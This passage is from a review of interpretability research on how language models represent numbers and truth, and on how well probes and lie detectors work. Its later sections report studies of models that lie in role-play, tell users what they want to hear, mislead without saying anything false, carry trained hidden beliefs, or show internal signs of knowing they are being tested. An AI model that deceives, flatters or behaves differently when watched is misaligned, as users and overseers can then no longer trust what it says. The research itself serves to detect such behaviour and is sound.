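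Qwen seems to handle three numbers in a similar way. At the second and third numbers, it records whether the current number is the largest so far, using one direction for each number's size. The transplants had weaker effects here, so Hindupur and colleagues measured changes in the scores of possible answers instead of in the answer itself.

### Whether the findings conflict

The results on addition and comparison are compatible because addition needs more precision. In the transplant experiments on comparison, the two numbers were always at least 10 apart. If Qwen's line were as noisy as GPT-J's, the difference between two readings would have a typical error of about 2.2, which would almost never reverse the order of two numbers 10 apart. Sums computed from the same line would be wrong about four times in five.

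This also limits what the comparison study shows. Qwen can also tell 57 from 58, but the transplants did not include such pairs. It might use the circles for these pairs, or compare the digits one at a time.

Line-breaking is a comparison too, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve for it. Line-breaking needs finer resolution, since one character can decide whether a word fits, but the two models also make the comparison at different stages. Claude's boundary heads compare the count and the width while computing how much weight to give an earlier token, when they can only take inner products. Qwen's head only copies the first number, and neurons do the comparison afterwards, for which a sum of two values on separate directions is enough. The studies used different models as well as different tasks, so it is unclear from them which difference matters most.

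A model can use both curved and flat structure within one task. Claude rotates curves to estimate the remaining space, then arranges that estimate so that a flat boundary is enough for the final decision. A linear probe would describe the last step well but the earlier one badly.

### Separating straight and curved parts

The studies of single tasks take a lot of work, and each covers one kind of problem. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tried a general method that doesn't require the researcher to know the shape in advance. The tangent space at an activation is the set of directions in which the activation can move and still be one that the network actually produces.

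If a feature lies along a fixed direction c with strength s, the activation is s·c. Changing s moves the activation along c, so the activation lies in its own tangent space. On a circle around the origin, the point (cos θ, sin θ) can move only along (−sin θ, cos θ), which is perpendicular to it. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space therefore keeps features stored along straight directions and removes those on circles around the origin. Projecting it onto the normal space, which contains the directions perpendicular to the tangent space, does the reverse. For other curves, the separation is approximate.

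Mackey and colleagues first tried this on a small network with 16 activations, trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53, and also to reproduce a short list of values. It stored the numbers on two circles and the list along straight directions. When they kept only the tangent part, the network still reproduced the list but added no better than chance. With only the normal part, it added correctly but reproduced the list badly. In this network, at least, each task used the expected part.

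Mackey and colleagues then applied the method to three language models, using a less direct measure. A tool called the J-lens multiplies an activation by its average effect on the final layer, then ranks tokens by how strongly this effect promotes them. They checked how highly it ranked the relevant token before and after each projection.

- In Qwen-2.5 7B, keeping only the tangent part improved the ranking on five of the six sets of tests, including arithmetic, and made no difference on poetry.
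- In OLMo-2 7B, keeping the tangent part helped with translation, typing errors and word associations, but keeping the normal part improved the ranking for arithmetic.
- In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the results were similar to OLMo's outside arithmetic. For arithmetic, either projection made the ranking worse, which suggests that both parts carry relevant information.

The results for arithmetic are loosely consistent with the evidence that some models add with circles, and Qwen's results with the straight readout that Hindupur and colleagues found. The arithmetic tests looked for intermediate results, not comparisons, and a J-lens ranking is not the model's own answer. Mackey and colleagues showed that the ranking can change without the output by making a small change to LLaMA's weights. For a sentence about fruit flies, "banana" fell to 83rd in the J-lens ranking and "toaster" rose to first, while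 the model's output hardly changed. The projections in the language models therefore show which part of an activation the J-lens can read, and only the small network provides direct evidence of which part the computation uses.

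## What probes show about what a model knows

Researchers who study addition or line-breaking know which quantity a correct model has to compute, and they can check an edit against it. Finding out whether a model represents a statement as true is harder, because a probe trained on true and false statements learns to predict the labels, and many properties other than truth would predict them equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers can label only settled statements, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices." Settled statements that are true are usually also widely believed, found in textbooks and easy to verify online. A probe for any of these properties would score well on the usual tests but could fail on disputed statements, where a truth probe would be most useful.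 Comparing the probe with a predictor that is given only the text, as *How High Is 0.6?* does, can rule out that the probe relies on cues in the wording, but not that it tracks widespread belief.

### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

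1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups.
3. Train a linear probe whose output lies between 0 and 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two versions, minimise the average of (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² over all questions.
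4. Answer "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would make the first term zero but result in a loss of 0.25 per question. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate.

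CCS assumes that truth lies along one direction, the same for every question. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting some prompts with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that the probe did not simply detect the answer the model was about to give, but it comes from a single model, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

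### Consistent features that are not knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can also minimize the CCS loss. If h is any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe with outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, replacing both outputs with 1 minus their value wherever the answer should change turns any probe into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers.

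Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to test whether a linear probe can compute such features and whether training would find them, which the theorems do not establish. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many training runs produced probes that identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

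K-means clustering and principal component analysis, two general-purpose methods with no consistency requirement, made the same mistakes, so CCS seems to find whatever differs most between the two versions of a question. The subtraction in step 2 removes the largest difference, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, but the next largest need not be knowledge. Plots of Chinchilla's activations still showed the sentiment as a smaller separation, so the activations did contain that information. A model that predicts text also has to keep track of what people in the text, such as Alice, believe, and Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to confuse such beliefs with the model's own knowledge.

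### Failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on pairs of plain statements and their negations, using LLaMA 30b. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so the probe was detecting the word "not". Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer and may have used differences that the subtraction didn't remove, as Steier's decision trees did with molecules.

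Probes trained with labels had a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell that makes no assumption about the geometry of truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks on statements about animals, cities and other topics, with hardly any negations. At LLaMA's last layer, the rebuilt probe was 83% accurate on scientific facts outside its training topics, but only 41% accurate on their negations. After the researchers added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

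An accuracy below 50% suggests that the probe had learned a feature that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that a probe could detect how closely words are associated instead of whether the sentence is true. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, as they are in "Beijing is in China".

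### A single truth direction

Marks and Tegmark looked for a linear representation of truth in the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." True and false statements separated in plots of the activations, but not always along the same direction. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and then lined up. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in this model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark think that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent more abstract properties.

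They also checked whether their probes were detecting likely text. For statements that a word does not have a given meaning in another language, truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the log probability the model gave the statement, because the most probable ending is usually the false one. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at classifying such statements as true or false. The models must therefore encode something related to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

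To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark moved activations along them and asked the model to label a translation "TRUE" or "FALSE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with training data on cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic-regression direction 0.33, although the two were about equally accurate as probes. But a difference-of-means direction from the likely-text data scored 0.70. In the test translations, truth and probability had a 0.95 correlation, so the edits are weak evidence that the model uses truth rather than probability. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

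### A plane for truth and negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures with a second direction. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic. The general direction t_G points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements and points the other way for negated ones.

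A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from the topic's average, so the probe's reading is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If the two directions have equal length, the probe's reading on negated statements is zero, so it is useless for them. If t_P is longer, the probe systematically misclassifies them, which would explain an accuracy of 41%.

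The product τp is +1 when the statement would be true without the "not". Truth is therefore the product of this value and p, which is the four-point problem again. A model with a separate direction for τ has already computed this second product, and a linear probe can read it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2, one for truth, one for the truth of the unnegated statement and one for the presence of a negation.

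In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4. On negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they worked on both kinds only in the middle layers. The early layers probably represent whether the statement would be true without the "not", and later layers take the "not" into account.

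Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses the general truth direction and a direction for negation, and trained it on LLaMA3-8B's activations for equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The table shows its accuracy.

| Test | Two-direction classifier (%) | Logistic regression (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
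| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

On new topics, logistic regression did as well as the two-direction classifier, so balanced training data seem to be enough there. The two-direction classifier did better on new kinds of statement. In the role-play scenarios, the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, as when it played an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The role-play results come from only 104 replies, which one of the researchers labelled by hand.

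The truth subspace in this account is a flat plane, so it does not require a curved probe, but the plane may be incomplete. After Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that the model also has features specific to that topic. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 and a full linear probe reached 0.989.

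### Other kinds of lie and newer models

Later tests covered more kinds of dishonesty. Bhandari and colleagues cite several studies in which truth probes transferred poorly to new datasets or were sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not. A probe trained on a dataset called "expectation inverted lying" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. Reversing its output would have raised this to about 0.72, so its output contained relevant information with the wrong sign.

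Training on all the datasets together produced directions that worked well on every dataset. Poor transfer from one dataset therefore does not prove that a model lacks a general truth direction, since the probe may have relied on something specific to that dataset. Transfer between sycophancy and the five types was substantially better in base models than in chat models. The further training that chat models receive evidently changed how they represent sycophantic lies, so a probe that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

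*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were activation probes, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, after checking for the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on tasks outside their training. According to a summary of the study, most existing models trained for such tests do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

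The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these 13 models. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that showed in the written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. This result is serious for truth probes because success on prompted lies did not predict success on trained ones.

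Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe that labels every statement true or false also does so when the model has no relevant information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) instead uses a probe with more than two classes.

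### How the prompt shapes a direction

A difference-of-means direction also depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured this for evaluation awareness, the internal signs that a model is responding to a test rather than to ordinary use. He wrote six prompts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as normal deployment, then combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, he put the same task text into both prompts and subtracted one prompt's average activations from the other's.

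Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing. Adding more tasks would not have helped, because a single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

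The choice of framing could reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël correlated the probe's score with the logarithm of the number of parameters. When he kept the evaluation framing fixed and changed the deployment framing, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when he recalculated them on separate halves of the test items. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

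Noël notes that researchers build truth directions by the same subtraction, but he did not measure them. Truth directions may be less sensitive to the prompt, because Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements share a template, so most of the wording cancels in the subtraction, whereas Noël's two sets of prompts differ in wording by design. Still, Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised truth probes changed with unimportant details of the prompt. Researchers comparing truth directions across models should therefore build them from several templates and report the result for each.

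### Answers that a model never gives

A probe may also pick up information that does not appear in a model's answers. To test for this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, needed a definition of knowledge that applies to activations and outputs alike. For a given question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which a scoring method S ranks the correct answer higher:

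K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs).

A model has hidden knowledge if some scoring method that uses its internal activations gives a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of generating it ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and using the probability of "True" as the score, did so in five pairs. A linear probe did so in all eight.

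The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not appeared. The probe had a higher K than all three output-based scores for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

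Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Ranking answers to the same question tests knowledge better than classifying separate statements, because a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the model is unsure about the question. The size of the probe's advantage over output-based scores is less certain. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, and the study tried only three. Unlike those scores, the probe was also trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect. Some of its advantage could therefore come from learning what correct answers tend to look like, although the researchers chose types of question that are hard to guess.

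### Standards for belief

In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a representation deserves to count as a belief. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on statements that the model should be in a position to know.
- Coherence: the readings roughly follow logic and probability, and stay the same when someone rephrases a statement.
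- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation as a belief when it produces its output.

A probe can easily meet the standard of accuracy, but accuracy alone is weak evidence that it tracks truth, because so many other properties coincide with truth on labelled data. Researchers can test coherence without labels. For example, a probe's probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, although nobody knows which is true. However, "true and commonly believed" obeys the same rule when paired with its own negation, so coherence cannot isolate truth either. Herrmann and Levinstein also expect readings to work for combinations of statements, but Bürger and colleagues reported 75% accuracy on statements with "and" and "or", which falls well short of this.

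Geometry matters most for the uniformity standard. A direction that reverses between subjects fails this standard, because the researcher has to read it differently each time. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method more complicated than reading a single direction, such as reading complex sentences at later layers, if it worked across many subjects. A plane that covers both affirmative and negated statements therefore comes closer to the standard than a direction that covers only affirmative ones, and a curved representation could also qualify. The failures on sycophancy and on Cooney's trained models suggest that current probes meet the standard only in part.

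No probe can show by itself that a model uses the information the probe finds, as Harding's similar criterion also implies. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts stocks accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he does not believe them, and he invests according to his own beliefs.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. This test is harder for beliefs than for a board position or a plural noun because the effect of a belief depends on the task. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or one for $75. If an edit makes the model treat "75 is bigger than 50" as false, the model should recommend the $75 record player and explain that this one is cheaper. Marks and Tegmark's edits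 changed only whether the model labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". That is much weaker evidence of belief than a changed recommendation would be, because the prompt was a direct request for the label.
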